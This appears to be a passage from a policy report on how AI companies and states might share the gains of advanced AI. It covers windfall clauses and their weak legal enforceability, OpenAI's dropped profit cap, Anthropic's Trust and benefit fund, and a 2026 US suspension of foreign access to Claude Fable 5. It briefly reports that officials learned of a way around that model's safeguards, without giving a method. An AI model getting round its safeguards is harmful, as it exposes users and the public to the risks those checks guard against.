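The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. This would work well against a firm that reported its windfall and then refused to pay. Will Greenman, who discussed the problem with Bridge, agreed that the distributor could easily prove its loss in this case. He was more worried about a firm that broke the promise earlier. Suppose a shareholder privately believes that one of the firm's units has a 30% chance of triggering the clause soon. He persuades the firm to sell the unit to a company that never signed the clause, in return for shares in that company, which the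 firm then gives to its own shareholders. They still own the technology, but the clause no longer covers it.

If the distributor sued, a judge would have to value profits that nobody had yet made. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could see were reasonably likely when they signed. If a loss depends on what might have happened, the judge estimates the chance, but ignores it if it is speculative. In 2028, the claim that a small research unit would soon earn more than 1% of world output might sound absurd, and the best evidence for it would be in the firm's own files. If the lost payments would have been worth $1 trillion, a judge who put the chance at 30% could award $300 billion, one who put it at 2% would award $20 billion, and one who thought it fanciful would award nothing.

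The clause's supporters argue that directors may lawfully sign it because a windfall is so unlikely. The firm's lawyers could give the same reason for awarding the distributor almost nothing.

The distributor might instead ask for specific performance, an order that the firm do what it promised. English judges grant this at their discretion, but not to somebody who gave nothing in return for the promise, which rules it out for a pure gift. They refuse it where money would be adequate compensation, as it seems to be for a missed payment. They also will not order a firm to break its contract with a third party that acted in good faith, so an honest buyer would keep the technology.

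An injunction could stop the sale, but the distributor would have to learn of the plan in time, and a firm can transfer software rights instantly. English courts can undo some transactions that cheat creditors, but the distributor would have to show that the firm sold the technology for much less than it was worth, which again means proving how much an unfinished AI system will earn.

Writing an enormous fine into the contract may not avoid these problems, because English courts strike out a penalty clause that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the contract kept.

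### When breaking the promise is cheaper

Lawyers and economists speak of efficient breach when it costs less to break a contract and pay damages than to keep it. Suppose a firm owes $200 billion under the clause. If it refuses to pay, it expects a 30% chance of losing in court and having to pay in full, and it will spend $1 billion on lawyers whatever happens. Refusing then costs

0.3 × 200 + 1 = $61 billion

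on average, which is $139 billion less than keeping the promise. Refusing would still be slightly cheaper if the firm had a 99% chance of losing. At 30%, it could spend almost $140 billion on its lawyers and still come out ahead, and that much money might well improve its chances.

For a 30% risk of losing to deter the firm from withholding payment, a loss would have to cost it at least $663 billion, more than three times what it owed. A distributor that wrote such a sum into the contract would risk having an English judge strike it out as a penalty.

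American law may offer a little more. *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* (Parisi, Porat and Bix, 2024) discusses a rule in an influential summary of American law that lets courts take away a firm's gains from a deliberate, profitable breach. A judge would look at the firm's gain, which may be easier to show than the distributor's loss. But if a firm gained $200 billion from a breach and courts took it away 30% of the time, the firm would still keep $140 billion on average, before legal costs.

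The calculation leaves out reasons to pay other than lawsuits, such as public goodwill, staff loyalty and fear of hostile legislation. The 30% chance of losing is only an example, and it is probably too low for profits the firm has already reported. If the chance were 95%, refusing would save $9 billion, and a scandal could easily cost a company more than that. For a quiet sale years earlier, 30% may be too high. Scandal, like the penalties in the repeated game, may also hurt less once the firm is rich enough to need fewer people.

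### Repairs, and doubts about them

Some repairs are easy. If the distributor gives something in return, the promise is no longer a pure gift, and English courts don't require that something to be worth much. In one case they accepted three used chocolate wrappers. The contract can also state its purpose in detail, which makes it harder for a firm to claim that a sale was innocent. Bridge would add an explicit duty to act in good faith, and a duty to give a day's notice before the firm trades rights in its technology for shares, so that the distributor has time to seek an injunction. But English courts tend to read good-faith duties narrowly. Some lower courts have become more generous, but it is hard to predict whether higher courts will follow them.

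The two sides could try to overcome judges' scepticism by agreeing in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect, which might stop the firm from denying it later. Bridge thought a court would probably treat this as a disguised penalty, because it would expose the firm to billions in damages over payments that might never have come due. In Delaware, the statement might also undermine the directors' justification for signing, which was that a windfall was very unlikely.

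A panel of AI experts could set the damages instead. The firm would want sceptics on it, and even a fair panel would know less about the firm's research than the firm does. If the firm privately put the chance of a windfall at 60% and the panel said 10%, the firm could buy its way out for about a sixth of what it thought the promise was worth.

Bridge also recommended considering a clause that promises shares instead of cash. English judges are more willing to order a firm to hand over something that money cannot replace, and a special class of shares that nobody can buy on the market may qualify. But creating a new class of shares and issuing it to an outsider requires 75% of the votes by default, so a firm with reluctant investors might be unable to do this. DeepMind would have less trouble, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it.

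Giving the distributor shares does not stop the firm from selling the technology either. If the distributor receives them only after profits pass the threshold, a firm that sells its best unit beforehand never has to issue them. It would be safer if the firm issued the shares on the day it signed and put them in a trust, with rules against dilution. The shares could rank behind everybody else's and be worth very little at first. The distributor would already own part of the firm, though it would still have to watch for a sale designed to strip the company of its value.

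The parties could also choose a different country's law, and Bridge advised firms outside England not to choose English law. Delaware may be a better place to bring a claim. Its courts now presume that contract terms requiring specific performance are enforceable, and they give merging companies more freedom to set their own remedies, according to *Merger Remedies Unbound* (2025). But those terms are negotiated between merging companies, and a judge might treat a charity's claim to a tenth of a firm's profits differently.

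Widespread adoption could cause a legal problem. If several leading firms signed and publicly urged others to do so, the UK's competition authority might treat this as collusion and declare their contracts void. Bridge thinks this is unlikely, but he points out that a firm close to a windfall might welcome such a ruling, because the firm would risk a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover but would be permanently free of the clause.

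Bridge also assumes that judges will go on applying the law much as they do today. Parliament could still cancel the clause by statute or take over the firm's assets, and a government that wanted the windfall for itself would have a reason to. By the end, he was less confident in an English clause than when he started, and he shelved the project in 2023.

### Could a clause make the race safer?

If everybody expects the clause to work, it might do more than share out the gains, because a firm that expects some benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analysed this effect in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a clause to an earlier model of an AI race.

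In the model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Firms may also dislike one another's success, and this is represented by a level of enmity. At 0, a firm values a rival's win as much as its own, and at 1, a rival's win is as bad for it as a disaster.

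Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.3, and winning is then worth about s − 0.3 to the runner-up. Losing is worth 0.2s, because it values a rival's safe victory at a fifth of its own. It will accept defeat only if 0.2s is at least s − 0.3, which means s can be at most 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would lower its own safety level and overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 62.5%.

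Now suppose that all the firms have pledged to give away half of the prize. The model needs one more number, "donation enmity", which measures how much the firms mind the money going to good causes. At 0.2, a firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The effect is the same as if the firms disliked one another less:

effective enmity = enmity × (1 − pledged share) / (1 − pledged share × donation enmity)

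With these figures, it is 0.8 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. The leader's safety rises to 0.3/0.44, or 0.675 with the unrounded divisor, and the chance of disaster falls to 32.5%.

The winner gives away half of its prize and is still better off. It values the half it keeps and the half it gives away at 0.9 in total, and it now has a 67.5% chance of getting that, so its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.61. The loser's rises from 0.075 to about 0.34. This helps explain why Bova and colleagues find that firms would gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

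Safety depends heavily on the size of the pledge. Under the illustrative rates from 2020, a firm earning 2% of world output would give away about 10% of its profit. In this example, a 10% pledge raises safety only from 0.375 to about 0.41, and making the winner completely safe would take a pledge of about 68%.

Bova and colleagues describe early pledges as credible, but they show this only in a limited sense. They compare firms agreeing to a clause before anyone knows who is ahead with firms agreeing to one after learning one another's capabilities. They find that firms rarely want to back out when they learn where they stand. This is useful because a firm that discovers it is in the lead might otherwise leave before the race is over.

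Bova and colleagues assume that the winner will pay. Their model's equations subtract the donation from the winner's prize, so the winner never gets to choose. They acknowledge that a real winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and they hope that firms with so much to gain will find a way to commit themselves. Once the race is over, the prize is worth 1 to a winner that keeps everything and 0.9 to one that pays, and the pledge can no longer make the race safer.

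If the firms foresee this, they will race as though nobody had signed, and the winner's safety will fall back to 0.375. If they all expect a 30% chance that the winner will pay, as in the example of efficient breach, the same reasoning gives a safety level of about 0.43. A clause that nobody can enforce would therefore lose most of its effect on the race long before any payment was due.

### Who would control the money

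The distributor is meant to be independent, but a firm might try to choose one that suits its managers. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 online post, argues that in practice the managers would decide where the money went. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of a firm has a claim to 10% of its profits, to spend as he likes. If the firm gives away half of its profits and he picks the causes, he has a claim to 5% for himself and can direct another 50% to anything that passes for philanthropy. The post argues that for a billionaire with strong political views, this would be roughly as good as having the money personally.

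This would make winning more attractive to chief executives and losing more alarming, the opposite of what a clause is supposed to do. The clause can also fail in the model of the race. If the winner values the money it gives away as highly as the money it keeps, and the loser dislikes the winner's causes as much as the winner's victory, the clause has no effect and safety stays at 0.375. The ordinary investors who lose half of the profits would also include many people with pensions.

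One reader replied that O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the money into bodies outside the firm's control. The author answered that he knew of no firm that had signed a windfall clause, or anything similar, and had set up a legally binding trust to go with it. Even if a firm meant to do so, its managers would presumably have a lot of say over who ran the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues want safeguards against improper influence, but they also suggest letting firms have some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. The author prefers remedies that fix the beneficiaries in advance. An equal cash payment to every person, for example, would leave managers little to decide, though it could be hard to deliver.

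O'Keefe and colleagues cite a precedent that shows why the choice of distributor matters. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from the uranium it mined during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque to pay for social welfare in the colony. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits. The people the money was supposed to help had no contract with the company and no say over the governor.

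Anthropic's public benefit fund avoids one of the clause's difficulties. The company is committing shares now, so nobody would have to prove in court that a windfall was coming. But the fund has no independent distributor that could sue.

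## What AI companies have pledged and who could hold them to it

From 2019, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a rule rather like a windfall clause, which limited what its investors could earn and promised the rest to a nonprofit. It dropped the rule in 2025, when profits were still far below the limit. Anthropic has since pledged some of its shares, and politicians have proposed taking shares or taxing them. Recipients would want to know who can change each arrangement, who can sue or vote over it, who chooses the beneficiaries and what has happened so far.

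### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and sold stakes in it. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's, and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to profits above the cap for about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

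Whether this was a good trade depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps entitled investors to the first $1 trillion of profit. If the company earned $500 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion from a 26% stake. If the company earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements would give it the same amount if the company earned about $1.35 trillion. So the trade leaves the nonprofit better off if the company is an ordinary success and much worse off if it earns a windfall, which is what the cap was meant for.

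The right to extra shares would narrow that gap. OpenAI's defenders can also say that a company with a cap might never have raised enough money to earn $10 trillion. Investors could press this point because OpenAI needed their money, while the people who stood to gain from the cap had nothing it needed. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI's need for funds determined most of its structure and that nobody ever judged the result ideal.

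### The attorneys general

In the United States, the people a charity is supposed to help usually can't sue it, so the state attorney general enforces its purpose on their behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its offices in California, so the attorneys general of both states could act for the public when OpenAI planned to restructure. OpenAI had wanted to free its for-profit company from the nonprofit's control, but it gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. They let the rest go ahead in October on conditions.

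This is probably the best example so far of an external check changing what an AI company did about a promise to the public. The Foundation kept the power to appoint every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. But the attorneys general did not preserve the cap. Their conditions mostly concern who controls the company and how it handles safety, and leave the Foundation to decide who gets the money.

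Fried doubts that the Foundation will use its powers. According to Gioino, Fried argues that its directors are no more constrained than the board was in 2023, that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If the company stopped paying dividends for ten years to build more data centres, the Foundation, as a shareholder, would be the natural party to object, but most of its directors would have made that decision themselves.

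The attorneys general could still step in, but they could also relax the terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked them to do so. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. Attorneys general are elected, and a future one might care more about keeping a large employer in the state than about a charity's mission. Only voters in Delaware and California choose them, so the bookkeeper in Ohio has no vote.

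The Foundation announced in 2025 that it would put $25 billion into health and protection against the dangers of AI. Boston 25 News reports that it committed $1 billion in 2026 to build up its grantmaking. That is a large sum for a charity, but less than 1% of what the Foundation's stake was worth the previous October. The money is also for causes, so a laid-off worker has no particular claim on it.

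### Two attempts to hold OpenAI to its mission

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The board members most concerned with safety then lost their seats. Like Ben & Jerry's board, OpenAI's board had decision rights it could not enforce, in this case because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them.

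The staff had the enforcement power, and they used it on behalf of the chief executive. That power might fade if AI systems come to do most of the research, because a threatened walkout would matter less and whoever holds the formal votes would find it easier to use them. This could help a careless board as much as a conscientious one.

The other attempt was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He claimed that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him, but the trial did make public former board members' testimony that Altman had misled them.

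Musk's case reached a jury because he could make a claim about money he had donated, and because he could pay for years of litigation. Most recipients have neither advantage. He also owns a competing AI company, so he had reasons to sue that had nothing to do with sharing benefits. A single verdict against such an unusual plaintiff is weak evidence of how a court would treat a claim by an attorney general, but it does suggest that recipients shouldn't count on a rich rival to enforce promises for them.

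### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders considered these problems before the company had many benefits to share. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company points out that stockholders' legal power over directors pushes directors to put stockholders' finances first. To address this, it gave a special class of stock to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The stock pays nothing, and its purpose is to elect directors.

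Zinner describes the Trust as it stood when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs a further approval, and the founders' share decides the other three. The Trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the time. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rules on independence.

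The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it would have to act through the directors it elects. So if the trustees thought the company was neglecting the public, they would have to persuade or replace four directors, who would then have to outvote the other three.

Under the structure Fried studied before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. He considers this the best feature of the design, because trustees who can lose their jobs will avoid doing anything extreme. "They can't go too far," he told Gioino. Investors have good reason to agree, since Unilever's share price fell when the Ben & Jerry's board started a dispute over sales in Israel. But recipients might want the trustees to go quite far, for example by insisting that the company give away a fifth of its profits.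 Investors would pay for that, and they could abolish the Trust.

After the listing, the founders and employees have the most power. On thezvi's detailed reading of the company's filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on this through another special class of shares, which the company allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. This is a clever way to give more say to people who are less interested in money, but it also means that a pledge to share benefits gives power to the donor rather than the intended recipients.

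The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their combined 50.1% of the general vote, so any four of them can direct all of it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

The public cannot go to court over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough could enforce the agreement that set up the Trust. Its author first suspected a loophole, but an outside adviser told him that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its own rules. That may be right, but the company and its stockholders are the parties the Trust is supposed to restrain.

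The design is more careful than OpenAI's in one respect, because the founders have planned for their own departure, when the type shift problem would be at its worst. Once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace all the directors at once. If the Trust's stock passed to someone who did not share the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's terms on public benefit. In thezvi's reading, the Trust would run the company after most of the founders had left. He thinks the Trust looks like a competent governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body.

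Nobody has yet seen the Trust oppose the founders on something they cared about, and Fried would wait ten or fifteen years before calling the structure a success. The company has since gone public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said.

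Amodei was talking about safety, and his words should discourage an investor who wants Anthropic to cut corners. A recipient might hear them differently, because political pressure is one of the few things the bookkeeper could use to influence the company, and a company rich enough to ignore bad political pressure can ignore good pressure too.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's money for the public would be in the Public Benefit Fund, which has no power of its own, while the Trust has power but no duty to pay anybody. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

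The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so 5% is worth about $75 billion at that price, far more than a windfall clause would have produced so far. Under the rates in the previous section, a firm owes nothing on its first $120 billion of yearly profit, and Anthropic's operations only recently began to make money.

The increases matter more than the 5% if the company keeps growing, but their size is unclear. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company grows tenfold, to $15 trillion. If each step means a further rise of half the baseline, there are eighteen steps, and the fund could reach 41%. If each step means a rise of half over the previous step, there are only five, and the fund could reach 15%. The second reading seems more likely, because few investors would accept the first. The two readings differ by nearly $4 trillion. The board can also avoid the question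 by adding nothing, which would leave the fund at 5%, or $750 billion.

| Anthropic worth $15 trillion | Steps | Fund's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is half the baseline | 18 | 41% | $6.15 trillion |
| Each step is half the previous value | 5 | 15% | $2.25 trillion |
| Board adds nothing | 0 | 5% | $0.75 trillion |

So, as one would expect from the repeated game, the company has firmly committed only to the part of the pledge that costs it little today, while the part that would grow with the company depends on the goodwill of a future board.

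Three days after the announcement, the stockholders had not yet approved the plan, and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company had not published the baseline either. It promised those details in the coming months, along with a report on its progress towards its mission. If the plan went to a general vote after the listing, the founders could pass or reject it without anyone else's support.

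Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company, which gives Anthropic a lot of freedom. Boston 25 News explains that a charitable foundation must give away at least 5% of its endowment each year, while Anthropic's fund could give away nothing for a decade. The fund also has to disclose less. Because its assets still belong to the company, an attorney general would find it much harder to treat them as charitable money and intervene, as California and Delaware did with OpenAI.

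The structure that leaves the bookkeeper without a claim may also be what allows the fund to pay her. Anthropic wants to be able to make direct payments, and an ordinary American charity can't simply send people money because a new technology has made their work less valuable. The company also gets no tax deduction until it moves shares to a public charity.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement reflects "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said "Trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure is annoying." Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but wanted to see evidence.

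Anthropic could address much of this by giving the shares to an independent trust, naming the beneficiaries and letting the trustees sue. The pledge would then be about as binding as American property law can make it, but Anthropic would lose the flexibility it has said it wants. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together come to about 20% of its shares, so the earlier pledges cover roughly 15% of the company's shares. How binding each of those is depends on its own terms.

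### Public stakes and taxes

Laws can also make companies share, and in 2026 several people who disagree about most other things proposed ways to do this. In April, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those with no investments. Some of these ideas borrow from Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public fund built from the stock of AI companies. Altman has reportedly offered 5% of equity to a US fund. Sanders has a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies.

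At Anthropic's offer price, a 5% stake shared among 340 million Americans is worth a one-off $220 or so each, and a 50% stake about $2,200. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% a year, the yearly cheque would be about $9 or $88. Even the larger figure wouldn't replace a wage, though stakes in other AI companies would add to it.

An executive who offers the public a 5% stake while a senator asks for 50% may be bargaining, or may believe that a modest stake is good policy. Either way, a voter comparing the two proposals should look at how easily each could be undone.

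| | Who could reverse it | What a company could still do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own fund | The company, until the money goes out | Pay late, pay little or change the purpose |
| Shares owned by a public fund | Congress, by selling them or redirecting the income | Withhold dividends, issue new shares or move business elsewhere |
| One-time tax on stock | Congress or the courts, but only with difficulty once the government has collected it | Delay, sue or relocate before it takes effect |
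| Yearly tax on profits | Congress, in any year | Shift or hide profits and lobby for a lower rate |

A public fund owns its shares, so the company can't take them back without a change in the law. That makes them much more secure than a gift held in the company's own subsidiary. But shares don't guarantee an income, because directors decide on dividends, and a growing company can spend its profits on data centres for a very long time. The fund could sell some shares instead, but it would then own less of any later windfall. If the shares came with votes, the public would also have a say in the company's decisions, though at Anthropic the founders could outvote it with their 50.1% of the votes.

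A government that owned part of the AI industry would earn more money for the public when the industry did well, but it might then be slower to protect the public by imposing expensive safety rules or breaking up a monopoly. This worry grows with the size of the stake, so it applies more to Sanders's 50% than to Altman's 5%.

The government can collect a one-time tax while it can still make the companies pay, so the recipients don't have to rely on anyone's willingness to pay in 2040. A yearly tax would raise more if profits rose sharply, because it would take a share of whatever the companies earned, but it would only work if the government could still see the profits and seize them. However, the courts might strike down a one-time tax, since the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and opponents would argue that a tax on owning stock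 is a direct one. Investors who fear a second one-time tax may also put their money elsewhere.

Neither a stake nor a tax solves the problem Acemoglu described, that nobody can enforce a promise against the state. A future Congress could spend the fund's money on the army or pay only its own supporters. Recipients can vote, which gives them much more say over Congress than they have over Anthropic's board. That protection lasts only as long as elections continue and the companies don't become powerful enough to control Congress.

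Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and the voluntary pledges may reduce the demand for them.

Nearly all of these schemes would reach only Americans. The public fund, the tax and Musk's share for every American child are designed that way. Daniela Amodei has spoken of "ensuring that everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity", and Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation can spend their money outside the United States, but nothing obliges them to.

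A bookkeeper in Manila could lose her clients to the same software as a bookkeeper in Ohio. But she can't vote for Congress or for the attorney general of Delaware, and no American politician will lose a seat because she gets nothing. Her best hope is probably her own government, which can tax the company's sales in the Philippines or try to bargain for a share of the benefits.

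## What is offered to states that do not control advanced AI

The government of the Philippines has no leading AI company at home to tax and no vote in Washington. Beyond what its citizens can buy, most of what it gets from advanced AI will depend on what the leading countries and companies agree to give. The offers so far have been small. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to help developing countries use AI. Its export credit bank approved nearly $8 million of finance for foreign buyers of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes "shared benefits" as one of its three principles. These examples come from a 2025 report by Clare and colleagues on what a much larger scheme could share and why anyone would pay for it.

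### Why a leading state would share

Clare and colleagues describe three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. Some people want AI to speed up growth in poorer countries and make up for the jobs it destroys. Others want those countries to have technological self-determination, meaning the ability to build and regulate AI for themselves. A leading state may also share benefits to advance its foreign policy. Sharing can win support for its preferred rules, keep customers away from a rival's products, bring help in enforcing its limits on chip exports, or give a competitor less reason to race to develop AI.

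The motive behind a promise affects how long it is likely to last. A donor who wants to end poverty still has that reason to give after becoming much richer, and can afford it more easily. A government that gives aid in return for help against a rival has a reason to continue only while the rival matters. Suppose the United States gives the Philippines cheap access to American models to keep it from buying Chinese ones. If the American lead grew so large that nobody wanted the Chinese models, the United States would no longer have that reason to keep access cheap.

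The more durable motive is also the weaker one. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target.

Clare and colleagues also consider whether benefit sharing is needed, since ordinary trade may spread AI widely. At early 2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month. That was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast, and most of the world could download free models that were nearly as good as the best. On this view, a bookkeeper in Manila may gain more from cheap software than from any treaty. She would still need reliable internet access, which about a third of the world's people lack, as well as companies willing to sell to her and governments that allow it.

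### What the giver can take back

A leading state or company can share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. If the sharing stops, what the recipient still has depends greatly on which of these was shared.

Resources include chips, cloud computing, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. A country keeps the chips it has received, but they go out of date and are of little use without engineers and electricity. The provider can withdraw cloud computing at any time. Nobody can take back an education, but the people who received it may leave. By one estimate, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

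The danger in sharing chips or cloud computing is that someone may use them to build a system that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A cloud provider can check what its customers are doing. Researchers are also studying controls built into chips, which might eventually let a seller restrict chips it has already delivered. These controls would make sharing chips safer, but recipients would have less reason to prefer chips to cloud computing.

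Offering access to a hosted model is less risky for the provider than sharing downloadable weights, because a provider that keeps the weights can refuse dangerous requests and change the rules later.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a government can spend it on hospitals as easily as on computers. It also doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities. A provider can't easily recover what it has paid, but it can stop the next payment. Clare and colleagues discuss an international fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund's value would rise with the companies', giving poorer countries some insurance against the disruption those companies cause. The fund would be more secure than an aid budget that a parliament votes on every year, provided it really owned the shares and the companies' home governments did not seize them.

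The risks in this table are rough judgments about gifts of frontier technology. Older models and small numbers of chips would carry much less.

| What is shared | Can the giver stop it? | What the recipient still has | Risk of spreading dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | It can refuse to send more | Working chips, for some years | High in large numbers |
| Cloud computing | Yes, at once | Whatever it has built and saved elsewhere | Moderate, because the giver can check their use |
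| Training and know-how | It can end the courses | Skills, unless the people emigrate | Hard to control once taught |
| Hosted model | Yes, at once | Work already done with the model | Lower, because the provider can refuse requests |
| Model weights | No | A model that slowly falls behind | Highest, because nobody can recall it |
| Money | Yes, before each payment | Whatever it has received | Low, unless it pays for chips |

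States tend to worry least about sharing technology they can later cut off. A leading state that shares cautiously will therefore offer hosted models and cloud computing first, which leave the recipient most exposed to losing access.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The two models share the same underlying system, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around those safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration that exposed a few minor, previously known security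 flaws, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic switched off both models for everybody because it could not reliably tell which of its users were American, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Customers who reached the models through Amazon's cloud service also lost access. The company's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

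National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order behind the suspension as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It advised businesses to find every internal tool that relied on the two models and consider disabling it or switching it to something else. A contract would not have kept the service running for a foreign customer, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had agreed to supply.

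Foreign governments could do little more. The European Commission began assessing the effects, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Anthropic's executives negotiated with the Commerce Department. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

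Mythos 5, the more powerful version, became available again only to vetted US organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

The case shows that the US government can end foreign access to a model hosted by an American company. Foreign users got Fable back after nineteen days because Anthropic wanted to sell it to them and persuaded the government to allow it. These users were ordinary customers, and nobody had promised them the models as a form of benefit sharing. During the interruption, they could still use models that had been Anthropic's best only weeks before. The government had a security reason for ending access, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

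They may also have been lucky that American customers lost the models at the same time. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, its American users would have kept their access and had less reason to complain. Better identity checks could easily make the next suspension last longer for everyone else.

According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical commentary, an earlier US executive order had explicitly ruled out any mandatory licence for frontier models, but the directive imposed one on Anthropic anyway. A foreign state that had accepted an executive order as security for its access would have learned that it offered little protection.

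European researchers drew different lessons. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin told a German press service that Europe must develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with American models and should secure access to them through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. The threats are probably the essential part, because they put pressure on the company's government, which a contract does not bind. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Rieck's approach would be slow because Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity to run them, and its best-known AI company, Mistral, has fallen far behind.

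Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most European firms were putting performance ahead of independence. That is reasonable for each firm, which loses little if a model disappears for three weeks. But every firm that builds its work around American models makes it a little harder for its government to refuse a later request from Washington.

### Restraint now, benefits later

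Every country is safer if all of them follow common safety rules, but each can gain an edge by ignoring them. Offering AI benefits only to countries that comply is meant to counter that incentive.

One version is "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe, lead author of the windfall clause report, proposed in 2024. He took the idea from Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger of weapons. As Clare and colleagues describe it, the United States would offer a global agreement and form an alliance of countries committed to developing AI safely. Members would also keep high-risk frontier models from non-members.

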